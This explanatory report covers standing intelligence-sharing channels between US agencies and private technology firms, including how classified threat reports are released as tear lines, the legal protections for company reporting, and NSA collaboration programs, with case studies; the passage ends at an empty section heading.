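# Standing intelligence liaison between US agencies and private technology firms

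## What is a standing intelligence liaison, and when is a warning actionable?

A standing intelligence liaison is a permanent channel between a US intelligence or law enforcement agency and a private company, with named people on both sides who exchange threat information before any particular incident. Agencies use these channels to warn companies of foreign spying and sabotage and to learn what the companies have noticed. When a company finds an intruder in its network, its security staff already know whom to call, and an agency that learns of a planned attack knows whom to warn.

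US agencies and technology firms need each other because each sees a different part of an attack. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and may learn that a hacking group is preparing to break into American companies. But US law bars it from accessing American computer networks, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hush-Hush NSA Lifts Veil on How Businesses Help Fight Hacks* (2021). The agency has warned that it cannot protect what it cannot see, CBS News reported. A company's staff can watch their own network closely, but they may not know who is behind a suspicious login or which other firms the same group has attacked.

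Morgan Adamski, then chief of the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with companies, said in a statement published on the center's first anniversary, "We only see part of the picture" (NSA, 2021). Combining what the agency and companies know has uses beyond warning. An NSA official told AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, that it had helped the agency work out faster who was behind specific incidents.

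Intelligence liaison now matters to frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, because anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, has the model. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that foreign spies are now targeting these companies. A month earlier, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) had ordered the NSA and other agencies to develop partnerships with willing companies to help secure their technology.

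### Who collects, who investigates and who assists

The NSA is part of the Pentagon and collects signals intelligence, meaning intercepted communications and other electronic signals. It also helps secure classified and military networks. For a long time it passed what it knew about foreign hackers to industry mainly through other agencies. That changed in 2020, when it opened the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center in a business park outside its fenced campus.

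The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) coordinates the 18 members of the US intelligence community and brings their reporting together. President Obama's directive *United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (White House, 2016) put the director's office in charge of "intelligence support" in serious cyber incidents, which includes building a shared picture of the threat and finding the gaps in it. The Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center did this work as a separate unit until Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, moved its core functions into other offices in August 2025. The director's office (ODNI) called the center redundant in a fact sheet, but officials who spoke to Defense One (2025) considered it critical for sharing cyber information across the US government and with other governments. Gabbard's successor, Jay Clayton, also chairs the administration's AI task force, according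 to *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026).

The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) leads counterterrorism and counterintelligence investigations across critical infrastructure and shares related threat information, according to *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. Under the 2016 directive, the FBI also leads the "threat response", in which investigators collect evidence at the site of an intrusion, work out who is responsible and look for other organizations that the same attacker has hit. That search can lead to a victim notification, in which an agency tells a particular organization that someone has attacked it or is attacking it.

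The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps organizations repair and protect their systems. It also coordinates the sharing of threat information across all 16 sectors that the government counts as critical infrastructure, from water to telecommunications. It does not spy abroad or prosecute anyone. CISA (2025) kept the 2016 division of roles in a draft update of the national plan for cyber incidents, but the agency's capacity to fill its own role has shrunk. By mid-2026 it had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, an overview by Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices.

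The Pentagon's cyber crime center, DC3, also helps by examining digital evidence and running an information-sharing program for the defense industrial base, the companies that supply the US military, along with their subcontractors and service providers. Terry Kalka, the program's director, said in a presentation that the center's mission is to "enable and inform" partners in law enforcement, cybersecurity and national security, and listed forensics and training among its services. Defense contractors must by law report certain cyber incidents to DC3, according to its *Defense Industrial Base Collaborative Information Sharing Environment Overview*. They may report other activity voluntarily.

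These roles can conflict during an incident. Investigators may want to preserve evidence or watch an intruder for longer, while the company wants to restore its systems. The 2016 directive requires responders to balance these aims and generally to defer to the affected organization on notifying other affected companies and the public. That deference gives companies a reason to call for help, since they keep some control over who finds out, but it could also delay a warning to the next target.

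### Four forms of contact

Agencies reach companies in four broad ways, which differ in how many people receive the same message and how much the sender can safely put in it.

The widest kind of warning is the advisory, a public notice in which one or more agencies describe a threat and how to find or stop it. For example, on September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused several Chinese AI firms of distillation attacks, which means training a rival model on large numbers of answers taken from another company's model without permission. The agencies called the tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). Anyone can read an advisory, including those it accuses, so agencies can publish only what they are willing to let an adversary know.

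A membership network distributes information to its members, which are often companies in a single industry. Many industries have an information sharing and analysis center, which gathers threat reports, analyzes them and sends them to members. Two days after the advisory on distillation, the water industry's center, WaterISAC, summarized it in *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). Water utilities generally don't have a frontier model to protect. A network can therefore spread a notice quickly to members who have no use for it.

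DC3's program for defense contractors is also a membership network. More than 1,300 companies take part under a voluntary agreement, according to slides from an August 2026 AFCEA event. The program shares what they report without naming them unless they waive anonymity, so a contractor can tell the others about an intrusion without identifying itself to competitors.

In an analyst-to-analyst exchange, specialists at an agency and a company discuss a particular hacking group or intrusion directly. Unlike readers of an advisory, they can ask each other questions. The NSA's center works this way with large technology and cybersecurity firms, under non-disclosure agreements that NSA's *Collaborative Partnerships* describes as the basis of the relationship. The center began with a single partner. About four years later, Adamski said it had more than 1,000, in contact through 800 "collaboration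 platforms", according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

The closest form is embedded liaison, in which an agency officer works inside the company or a company employee works inside the agency. It is hard to find in official descriptions of how agencies share information. GAO sorted the practices of 14 federal agencies into 11 methods, none of which consists of placing a person in a company. All 14 agencies gave briefings and issued written threat reports, nine used the industry centers, and three used federal collaboration centers of the kind that the NSA runs. The 2016 directive allows federal responders to be "co-located with the affected entity", but this is a temporary placement to respond to a significant incident that has already happened, not a standing liaison.

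An advisory is not a standing liaison, because it needs no relationship between sender and reader. A membership network may count as one if it gives each company a known contact at an agency, but the case is much weaker if it only forwards bulletins.

### Five questions about any warning

A warning is actionable if it is specific, timely and shareable enough for the recipient to make a change that limits harm. Five questions help establish whether a warning met that standard and whether a standing liaison deserves the credit.

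1. Was it specific to the recipient? A notice that foreign hackers are interested in telephone companies leaves each company to guess whether it is a target. A message that names one company's server, or supplies an indicator of compromise (a technical trace, such as an internet address or file fingerprint, that shows an intruder may be present), gives its staff something to look for.

2. Did it come in time to limit harm? One organization outside the federal government told GAO that the FBI had briefed it on a threat about five months after the threat was identified. Lateness is a matter of degree, since a warning that comes too late to keep an intruder out may still help to stop the theft of more data.

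3. Could it be shown to the people who had to act? The NSA's habitual level of secrecy was top secret, and almost none of the private companies it needed had staff with clearances to see such material, according to SC Magazine's *NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center marks a shift in spy agency's public profile*. Unless the agency prepares a version at a lower classification, a cleared executive may hear the warning and be unable to repeat it to the engineer who runs the network.

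4. Did they change something because of it? They might block an address, reset passwords, install a software fix or disconnect a machine. If the company had already done so for its own reasons, the warning made no difference, however good it was.

5. Did a standing channel carry it, or an improvised call? Officials can also telephone a company they have never dealt with. If that works as well, a permanent channel adds little. Its value lies in cases where a stranger's call would have gone to the wrong person, or where nobody would have believed it.

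Complaints from people who send and receive warnings match these questions fairly closely. GAO interviewed 14 federal agencies and seven other bodies, including industry councils and sharing centers. Thirteen of the 21 cited limits on sharing classified or sensitive information, ten cited a lack of timely sharing, nine cited a lack of actionable information, and eight cited limited relationships. GAO asked open questions and counted the problems raised, so a body that did not mention a problem may still have had it. Senders complained as well as recipients. Only seven of the bodies were nonfederal, so at least three of the ten that cited timeliness, and at least six of the thirteen that cited limits on sharing classified or sensitive information, must have been federal agencies.

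Nine federal agencies also told GAO that companies voluntarily share too little information with the government. None of the nonfederal bodies among the 21 raised this complaint. Companies are not always required to report incidents, and CISA officials said they received very few reports through the system they run for that purpose.

The inspector general of the intelligence community was more positive, reporting in 2023 that federal agencies had shared threat information in "a timely and adequate manner", according to a later GAO review. This may be compatible with GAO's own finding, because the inspector general checked whether agencies had met the provisions of a law on information sharing, whereas GAO's interviewers asked what hindered sharing. An agency can follow its procedures promptly and still send a company information it cannot use, so the recipient's experience is the better guide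 to whether a warning was actionable.

### Why success is hard to prove

Outsiders can seldom answer the five questions for a warning that worked. A foiled attack causes no theft or outage and usually leaves no public record. The company has little reason to announce that it was nearly breached, and non-disclosure agreements may discourage it further. Failures come to light more easily because customers, regulators and reporters take an interest in breaches. The published cases may therefore make the channels look less effective than they are.

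The NSA reports that its center and partners have "hardened billions of endpoints", meaning computers, phones and other devices, against foreign hackers. This may well be true, since one change by a large software company can reach an enormous number of machines. But it does not show how many of those devices anyone would have attacked, or what the company would have done without the NSA.

More precise figures have a similar gap, since they don't show how many thefts were prevented. In its first year the center ran a trial service that checked the internet addresses requested from the networks of 40 defense contractors and blocked dangerous ones. NSA counted more than 3.8 billion requests and 6.5 million blocked malicious domains. DC3 shared 131,000 indicators of compromise in fiscal year 2025, according to the AFCEA slides. Blocking is closer to a result than sharing is, because it stops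 a request from a contractor's network.

In 2023, GAO recommended that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, define outcome measures for the government's information-sharing initiatives. The office agreed that the measures were missing but rejected the recommendation. HSToday's *National Cybersecurity Strategy Needs to Address Information Sharing Performance Measures and Methods* reports that the office argued that nobody in the field had validated such measures and that developing them would probably take years. The objection has some merit, because measuring outcomes properly would require estimating what would have happened without the warning. In December 2024, the office nevertheless told GAO that it was working to add outcome measures to its fiscal year 2026 plan. GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

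GAO's auditors similarly asked CISA to assess whether the existing mix of sharing methods was the right one. In September 2025, CISA gave them agendas and notes from monthly classified briefings for infrastructure companies. GAO accepted these as evidence of effort but found no sign that CISA had determined the briefings' effect or compared them with the other methods.

The most useful evidence is a change that people outside the agency can check. In 2021 the NSA told Microsoft about five critical flaws in Exchange, its email server software, so the company could fix them. A software fix is public, and customers can see whether they have installed it. A recipient's account of what it did after a warning can also be useful evidence, especially if it gives dates and the company has no contract or favor to protect.

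## How does secret intelligence become a warning that a company may use?

Agencies keep most intelligence about foreign hackers secret because it could show the hackers how the agencies watch them. An agency that wants to warn a company can remove whatever would reveal its sources and methods and release the rest, though the warning usually loses detail. It can instead keep the information classified and give it to an employee of the company who holds a security clearance, but this limits who can hear the warning.

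Suppose the NSA intercepts a foreign hacking group's messages about a weakness in an American cloud provider's remote-access server, and the FBI wants to warn the provider.

### Getting the report released

The NSA's analysts first have to translate the messages, judge whether the hackers are serious and work out which company they mean. The hackers may mention only an internet address, which could belong to the provider or to one of its customers. The analysts must also be careful about naming the company, because American companies generally count as "US persons" and agencies may share information about US persons only under privacy rules. These rules also apply to warnings under ODNI's 2012 directive *Tearline Production and Dissemination*. An FBI reader may therefore see a report about an unnamed company and have to ask the NSA which one it is.

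The finished report carries markings that control who can receive it. Under ODNI's *Classification Management and Control Markings System* (2013), each paragraph shows its own classification level. The agency that wrote the report can also mark it ORCON, for "originator controlled", which means readers must get that agency's approval before passing it on. If the NSA marks a report ORCON, the FBI can read about the threat but needs the NSA's approval before telling the provider.

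The FBI needs a tear line, a part of the report that the NSA has written for release at a lower classification. The name comes from the idea that a reader could tear off the shareable part and leave the secrets behind, as the Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Directive Promotes Use of “Tearline” Documents* explains. The tear line should give the substance of the report without revealing sources, methods or operational details.

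In the example, the full report might record that two members of the group agreed during a call to attack the server on Friday with a particular tool. The tear line might say only that foreign hackers may soon try to exploit the server. The provider would learn where to look, but not the date, the tool or the reason for the FBI's confidence. If the NSA has not yet evaluated the threat, the tear line must also describe the source's credibility as "undetermined" or "potentially credible". A manager deciding whether to cut off customers while engineers repair the server would have little other information.

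Agencies must attach tear lines to many threat reports from the start, including most of those marked ORCON. Unevaluated threat information that identifies a specific American target or method of attack must come with an unclassified tear line. But several kinds of report are exempt, including finished analysis that combines many sources and some especially sensitive reporting.

If the tear line is missing or too vague, the FBI can request one from a designated contact at the NSA and propose wording for the NSA's approval. The NSA generally has seven days to answer a routine request and 24 hours for an urgent one. A request is urgent if it concerns an imminent threat to Americans or to the country, including its critical infrastructure. The NSA can refuse a request if it gives a reason. The FBI can then appeal to the head of the NSA, and the two agencies' heads can take an unresolved dispute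 to the DNI.

These deadlines are short, but they start only when someone requests a release, and an agency can meet them by refusing. They also do not apply to purely law enforcement investigations. One organization told GAO that an FBI briefing arrived five months late, but the formal release process may not have caused the delay. Analysts may have taken months to recognize the target, or the FBI may have held back the warning for its own reasons.

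The list of what agencies may leave out of a tear line is a more serious obstacle. It includes counterintelligence information, information from foreign governments that have restricted its use, and "sensitive compartmented information", a category that covers much signals intelligence. Foreign spying on an American company is a counterintelligence matter almost by definition, and the NSA learns about it largely through signals intelligence. Agencies may withhold these details but are not required to, so what a tear line includes depends heavily on how cautious the originating agency is.

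An analyst can sometimes avoid the problem by finding the same fact in a less secret source. ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) tells analysts to prefer the least classified reporting when several sources offer similar information of similar credibility. If an unclassified report lists the hackers' internet address, the FBI can send the address to the provider without exposing the intercept.

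### Getting it to someone who can act

The FBI must next choose how to deliver the warning. In a call, it can give the provider details about the provider's server that would be dangerous to include in a public advisory. But if several companies use the same server software, calling each one is slow, and the FBI may not know who they all are.

Delivery can also fail inside the company. A message sent to a general mailbox may sit unread over a weekend, and a company lawyer may want to review it before anyone touches the server. A standing liaison should shorten these delays. But if the company's contact asks a follow-up question, the FBI may need the NSA's approval to answer it, which could restart the release process.

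Giving the full report to a cleared employee avoids much of the rewriting. But besides a clearance, President Obama's 2009 executive order on classified information requires the employee to have signed a nondisclosure agreement and to have a "need to know", meaning that the employee's work requires the information in the report. Anyone the employee wants to tell must meet the same conditions.

Suppose the provider's security chief has a clearance and reads the full report in a government office. The chief is not allowed to describe its classified contents to an uncleared engineer, put them in company email or load a classified indicator into the company's monitoring software. The chief might be able to order the server taken offline without explaining why. But an engineer who does not know what the hackers planned cannot search the logs for signs that they have already broken in.

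A cleared reader who wants to tell more people can ask the originating agency to loosen the markings on the intelligence, and may formally challenge a classification that seems wrong. The reader still can't share it more widely while waiting for an answer. The company could have more employees cleared, but vetting often takes months, so they would need to be cleared before the threat appears.

A tear line does not always solve this problem, because it can still be classified. The directive calls for a lower classification level only "when possible". Moving a report from top secret to secret could help a defense contractor with many cleared staff, but not a startup with none.

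### Does an agency have to warn the target?

Intelligence agencies have a formal "duty to warn", but it concerns violence. James Clapper, then the Director of National Intelligence, established it in July 2015 in Intelligence Community Directive 191. It applies when an agency has credible and specific information about an "impending threat of intentional killing, serious bodily injury, or kidnapping", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agencies Have a “Duty to Warn” Endangered Persons* (2015). The target can be a place of business, but the threat must be to people.

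An agency can waive the duty to warn if a warning would unduly endanger its staff, sources, methods or operations, or if the target already knows of the threat. It may also deliver the warning anonymously to protect a source. The Federation of American Scientists found no statute or court ruling that forced agencies to accept the duty.

The directive probably does not require agencies to warn a company about most major hacks, because its definition of harm requires an injury that creates a substantial risk of death or causes serious, permanent disfigurement or impairment. The theft of customer records or model weights does not meet that definition, though an attack meant to disable a hospital's equipment might. Some people have hoped for a broader reading. *How Does Duty to Warn Extend to Cyberattacks?* (2015), a post on the national security blog emptywheel, noted that the NSA had interpreted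 "serious bodily harm" in its privacy procedures to include threats to property. On that reading, the NSA would have to warn a company such as Sony about a major hack.

Congress has since added procedural steps but has not widened the duty to warn. Under the statute in PolicyRisk's *Requirements with Respect to Duty to Warn Former Senior Officials*, an agency that warns a US person inside the country under the directive must immediately tell the FBI director, and the FBI must keep a record.

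Other rules do cover data theft. President Obama's 2013 executive order on infrastructure cybersecurity told agencies to produce unclassified reports of cyber threats to specific targets and set up a process for sending the targets those reports. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 also requires agencies to have procedures for sharing threat information with companies in classified and unclassified form. But both let agencies protect their sources, so an agency that considers an intercept too valuable to risk can choose not to warn a company about a theft.

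### What protects a company that reports to the government?

Companies hesitate for different reasons. If the cloud provider finds the hackers in its server, the logs it could share may contain customers' personal data. Customers could sue the provider for handing over the logs, and a regulator could use the logs as evidence of poor security. If the provider exchanges information with a competitor, someone might accuse the two of collusion.

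The 2015 act addresses these worries for companies that follow its rules. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), it protects them from liability when they monitor their own systems or share signs of an attack in good faith, and exempts this sharing from antitrust law. The liability protection covers monitoring but not "defensive measures", as WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025) points out, so a company that blocks an innocent customer by mistake cannot rely on it.

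Information that companies share under the act is exempt from federal and state disclosure requirements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), so a reporter could not obtain the provider's logs through a public records request. Sharing does not waive legal privilege, and the act limits how the government can use the information against the company in regulatory enforcement. It does not require anyone to share information or act on what they receive. Its protections can cover both manual reports and automated indicator sharing, in which computers exchange technical traces directly.

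It is less clear how well the act fits AI companies, since it does not specifically mention AI. A company that suspects a distillation attack may have records of thousands of accounts querying its model in a coordinated way, but those accounts may have logged in normally and violated only the terms of service. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI companies need to share. But he said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that the act would "absolutely" benefit from definitions related to distillation attacks.

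Companies also lost a protection for meetings in March 2025, when the Department of Homeland Security ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). The framework let officials and industry representatives confer without following the open-meeting rules for federal advisory committees. By early 2026, the department was planning a successor called ANCHOR. The 2015 act only partly replaces CIPAC, because it protects the exchange of threat information but not general advice on policy or planning.

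### A law that keeps expiring

Congress set the 2015 act to expire after ten years, on September 30, 2025. Its protections lapsed for about six weeks, until Congress revived them on November 12 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). They lapsed again on January 30, 2026, and President Trump signed a renewal through September 30 four days later, according to Orrick's *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill* (2026). Congress then extended the act to December 11 in a stopgap funding bill, according to Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

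As of December 5, 2026, the act is in force but expires in six days. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that the House version of the annual defense bill would renew it for ten years but the Senate version would not. Another short extension may be more likely. Government funding also runs out on December 11, and *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that senators expect another stopgap into February or March. Previous stopgaps have also extended the act.

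The main obstacle to a long renewal is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. Paul wants to attach an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, which is a separate issue from sharing threat information. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused Paul of confusing the act with the agency CISA, which shares its initials.

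Supporters of renewal argue that companies will share less if they fear lawsuits, leaving the government as poorly informed as before 2015. Thirty-five business groups told Congress in November 2026 that renewal had become more urgent because AI systems can find and exploit software flaws quickly. During a lapse, a company deciding whether to report an attack it has discovered also doesn't know if Congress will later restore the protections.

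The past year's experience gives this argument only modest support. Daniel said he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term renewal, although the uncertainty may have discouraged organizations from starting or expanding it. His group's members had already chosen to share, so he might not notice companies that never started. He did see fewer alerts from CISA, but attributed the drop to cuts in staff and money. A long renewal would not reverse those cuts or make the NSA release tear lines faster.

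Privacy was a central objection when Congress debated the act, because records of an attack can include information about people who did nothing wrong. The act requires companies to remove personal information before sharing, but only if they know it is there and is not directly related to a threat. It also lets agencies use what they receive to investigate some other crimes, including identity theft and espionage. Recent inspector general reviews have not found that anyone shared personal information in violation of the act, according to the Congressional Research Service. This is good evidence that participants follow the rules, but it does not address the criticism that the rules allow too much.

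## How does the NSA work with defense contractors and technology companies?

The NSA opened the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center in December 2020 so that its analysts could talk directly to the people who defend companies' networks. Morgan Adamski, who led the center until 2024, said in SIGNAL Media's *NSA Collaboration Center Cuts Cybersecurity Chaos* that going through other agencies was "great in certain circumstances" but did not allow a conversation in real time. In MeriTalk's *NSA cyber official discusses cyber partnerships*, Adamski called one-way sharing "a black hole" because the government sometimes sent information without context and companies' reports sometimes had little effect.

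The center is an unclassified facility, so company engineers can work with NSA analysts there without a security clearance. By 2022 it had added satellite sites in Georgia, Texas, Hawaii and the United Kingdom, according to NSA (2022). The agency also wanted to learn from companies. NSA's *Our Story* describes how the center combines intelligence leads with commercial data to identify hackers and find new ways to track them.

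### Two groups of partners

The center's main task is to protect the defense industrial base, which has too many companies for it to speak to each one. Adamski put the number at more than 300,000, and NSA (2024) put it at more than 100,000. The center therefore offers small defense contractors free security services and reserves most of its detailed discussions for large security, cloud and network companies. In early 2024, Adamski counted about 850 partners, including about 100 large businesses.

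Small contractors often have few or no security staff. At a security conference in August 2025, Bailey Bickley, who leads the center's work with the defense industry, described one that made custom radio equipment for the Pentagon (Defense One, *Small defense firms are tempting targets for nation-state hackers*, 2025). Bickley said that such companies often think they are too unimportant for a foreign government to attack, but that hackers who scan the internet in bulk can find them easily.

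The largest defense contractors have more to offer the NSA because their big security teams face foreign hackers every day and can describe how a hacking group behaves inside a network. Kristina Walter, who succeeded Adamski in June 2024, said in Federal News Network's *Cyber Leaders Exchange 2024* (2024) that the center uses these accounts to adapt its advice.

### Free services for contractors

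Any company with an active Pentagon contract or subcontract, or with access to the Pentagon's non-public information, can enroll. According to NSA's *DIB Cybersecurity Services*, the company emails the center, whose staff check that it qualifies. It then signs a short form and chooses one or more of four services. Commercial providers help set these up, sometimes in less than 30 minutes, and the Pentagon pays. Companies do not have to report incidents to the center, but any reporting duties in their contracts still apply.

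An AI company with a Pentagon contract can enroll on the same terms, and Bickley counts AI providers among the newer members of the defense industrial base. Enrolling also helps a contractor meet some of the Pentagon's security certification requirements, so even a small company that doubts spies would target it has a reason to join.

**Protective DNS** blocks connections to dangerous websites and servers. Suppose an employee of an antenna maker clicks a link in a fraudulent email. The employee's computer must ask a server in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory, for the numerical address that matches the link's domain name. If the company has enrolled, this request goes to a provider that works with the NSA. The provider checks the name against lists of malicious and suspicious domains. If the name is listed, the provider withholds the address, so the computer cannot connect.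 Otherwise, the provider returns the address and the employee notices no difference.

DC3's *DIB Support and Resources* explains that the lists combine commercial threat data with the NSA's own. Some of the NSA's indicators come from signals intelligence, but employees at the antenna maker don't need clearances because they don't have to read the intelligence behind a block. This avoids much of the difficulty of releasing a secret report, though the company may learn very little about who was trying to attack it. The filter also cannot stop a hacker who logs in with a stolen password or whose malware already contains a numerical address.

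By November 2024, the service had blocked 4 billion instances of malicious or suspicious activity, according to NSA's *National Security Agency Cybersecurity Services* (2024). The agency's own indicators accounted for more than 140 million of these, or about 3.5%. Contractors could probably have bought protection against much of the rest.

The share was far higher for a group of more than 20 companies that supply the US military in Europe with equipment such as satellite communications. The NSA's indicators accounted for 3.2 million of the group's 3.4 million blocked threats. The agency's intelligence may therefore be most useful to companies that foreign spies are targeting. But a few infected machines repeatedly requesting the same address could produce a similar figure, so the number of blocks is a poor guide to the number of attacks.

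The NSA can also learn from the requests. In one case, its analysts noticed contractors' computers looking up domains in a pattern typical of malware, although the domains were not known to be malicious. The analysts told the DNS provider, which found and removed a foreign government's malware from contractors' networks. The service gives the agency a partial view of networks that it is not allowed to access directly.

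**Attack surface management** looks for weak points in a company's systems that a hacker could reach from the internet. A provider first lists the machines the company exposes, such as websites and remote-access servers, including any the company has forgotten. Commercial tools then scan them for known flaws, and the company receives a report that ranks the flaws by urgency. The NSA adds what it knows about flaws that foreign hackers have begun to exploit.

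**Autonomous penetration testing** is the newest service and looks inside the network. AI-driven software from the security firm Horizon3 imitates an intruder and tries to reach sensitive files. The contractor fixes the flaws it finds, then runs the test again to check the repairs. By August 2025, about 200 contractors had used the tools and found more than 50,000 flaws, and they soon addressed more than 70% of them. In one test, the software took five minutes to find more than 3 million sensitive files about aircraft carriers and nuclear submarines. The flaw total includes both serious and minor flaws, but it is more informative than a count of blocked domains because it records changes that companies made.

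**Threat intelligence collaboration** is closest to a standing liaison. The NSA opens a secure channel to the contractor's security analysts and sends them non-public reports about threats to defense companies, and the analysts can reply with questions. Both sides agree not to disclose what they receive, so the contractor can discuss commercially sensitive details and the NSA can share more than it would put in an advisory. The service is less useful to a company with no analysts, which may need someone else to act on warnings for it.

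### Trading analysis with large companies

Cloud, network and security companies can partner with the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center without a defense contract. They apply, and the NSA vets them before the two sides exchange information under a nondisclosure agreement.

When the NSA learns of a threat, its staff choose the partners that could do the most about it, based on what those companies know and whom they serve. They pick out the details a defender could use, lower their classification as far as possible, and send them over each company's preferred chat platform, such as Microsoft Teams, Slack or Amazon Chime. Some channels connect the NSA to a single company, while others include many companies in the same sector.

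When the NSA sends a cloud provider details of new malware, the provider's engineers can write a detection rule and deploy it to protect every customer. If they need more technical detail to write the rule, they can ask for it. At a conference in March 2024, Adamski said partners sometimes tell the NSA that its information is "not helpful" and explain what they need instead, MeriTalk reported.

According to Adamski, preparing intelligence for release used to take weeks or months and now takes hours. The center has an advantage over the FBI or CISA here because it often wants to release reports that its own agency wrote. In those cases, it does not have to ask another agency for a tear line and wait. The NSA has not published data to support Adamski's estimate, which can cover only intelligence that the agency decided to release.

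In return, companies give the NSA valuable information that it may lack. When a cyberattack disrupted the satellite company Viasat's broadband service on February 24, 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, Viasat gave the agency technical indicators. These came too late to prevent the attack, but Adamski said in AFCEA's *On Point* that they helped the NSA understand the threat, and that the White House publicly blamed Russia soon afterward.

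The NSA's main argument for the model is that large companies can protect far more people than the agency could reach itself. It estimated in 2022 that its partners reached 2 billion devices. The alternative, in Adamski's words, is for the NSA or FBI to go "knocking on 1,000 doors". Rob Joyce, then the agency's cybersecurity director, said that "what we know is not as sensitive as how we know it". On this view, the NSA can often share useful information while protecting its source, but the information helps only if someone acts on it.

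This argument is good if the threat is malware that a security company can recognize or a flaw that a software maker can fix. It is weaker if hackers have stolen one employee's password and are after one company's secrets, because a cloud provider may have nothing to block for all its customers, and someone still has to warn that company.

Companies might also worry that working with a spy agency will make them targets or involve them in its hacking operations. Walter told The Washington Times (2024) that the center's partnerships play no role in offensive operations and that partners have not faced more attacks because of them. Walter argued that foreign governments would target these companies anyway. That seems right for a major cloud provider, but outsiders cannot check what the NSA does with everything it learns.

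### The Enduring Security Framework

The NSA also works with companies through the Enduring Security Framework, a group of officials and industry experts who write security guidance together. The NSA runs its secretariat, and its members come from the information technology, communications and defense sectors. In 2023, 17 government and 62 industry partners took part and released six publications, according to NSA (2023).

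The group concentrates on long-term problems. It worked with the center's first-year staff to publish five papers on threats to 5G mobile networks, and later wrote about software supply chains and how companies verify users' identities. Walter said in 2024 that the group was turning toward threats linked to China, including hackers' use of American telecommunications networks.

These publications can help a company decide how to build or buy a system, but they are not warnings in the sense used here. They are rarely about a particular recipient, and a group with dozens of members is unlikely to finish a paper in time to stop an intrusion. The members may benefit more from getting to know each other, because a company that has spent months writing guidance with NSA staff knows whom to call in an emergency.

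The Enduring Security Framework operated under the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which provided legal protections for meetings between officials and companies. Those protections ended in March 2025, making the framework's legal position less secure. The NSA still lists the framework among the offerings of its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center.

### Which warnings led to a change?

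The NSA's best-known disclosures to a company were of critical flaws in Microsoft Exchange that could have let an attacker run programs remotely on a customer's email server. Microsoft released fixes on April 13, 2021. It had not seen anyone use these flaws, but a month earlier it had revealed that suspected Chinese hackers were using different Exchange flaws to spy on thousands of American organizations. The White House required every federal agency to install the new fixes immediately, according to CBS News' *NSA alerts Microsoft to "series of critical vulnerabilities" in Microsoft Exchange*.

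The disclosure was an actionable warning because it identified particular faults in one company's product, came before any known attack and contained only information that Microsoft's engineers were allowed to see. Microsoft then fixed its software, but customers who failed to install the fix remained unprotected. Joyce pointed out that publication also showed hackers where to look.

A standing liaison may not deserve the credit. According to FCW's *Microsoft patches new Exchange CVEs, credits NSA with discovery* (2021), Microsoft said a security partner had reported two of the flaws through "standard coordinated vulnerability disclosure", a procedure that outside researchers also use, and that its own staff had found them too. Microsoft might therefore have fixed them without the NSA's help. The agency could also have reported them without the center, as it did with a critical Windows 10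 flaw in January 2020, almost a year before the center opened.

The NSA's willingness to report software flaws may matter more than the channel it uses. In the past, it collected flaws and kept them secret for its own spying. In 2022, the NSA told software makers about dozens of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that have no fix yet. It also reported a Windows flaw that year jointly with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. An attacker could have used the flaw to fake an identity, and Microsoft fixed it through automatic updates.

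A case involving Citrix, which makes software for remote access, is better evidence for a standing channel. One of the center's industry partners noticed Chinese hackers using an unknown flaw to target important defense contractors. The NSA immediately sent technical indicators to other contractors so they could search their networks, and spoke with companies daily for two months. Citrix's customers received a fix, and the number of vulnerable servers in the US fell significantly, according to the NSA.

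The warning came too late to prevent the first attacks but could still help contractors the hackers had not reached. It also depended on existing relationships, because one company had to trust the NSA with its discovery and others had to act on what the agency sent them. The NSA has not said how many contractors found intruders or avoided a theft.

The clearest success involved transport companies that carry cargo and provide other services for the US military. The NSA was supporting more than 50 of them when it found that hackers were trying to exploit known flaws in software that several were running. It alerted the companies at once. They responded within hours, installed fixes and confirmed that nobody had broken in.

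This case meets all five parts of the test. The NSA told particular companies about flaws in their own systems early enough to keep the hackers out, the companies could use what it told them, and they made the repairs through an existing program. They probably would not have acted within hours without the call, since the flaws were already known and they had not fixed them. However, the evidence comes entirely from the NSA, which did not name the companies, so nobody outside can ask them what happened.

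Jami Wise, an official at the NSA's China Strategy Center, said the agency learned that hackers were targeting a capability offered by one of the center's partners. The NSA bought one of the devices for its experts to examine and worked with four companies to "try to mitigate the threat". Wise's account, as The Washington Times reported it, does not include what the companies changed. The center also helped find Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that broke into American infrastructure.

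### What the partner numbers leave out

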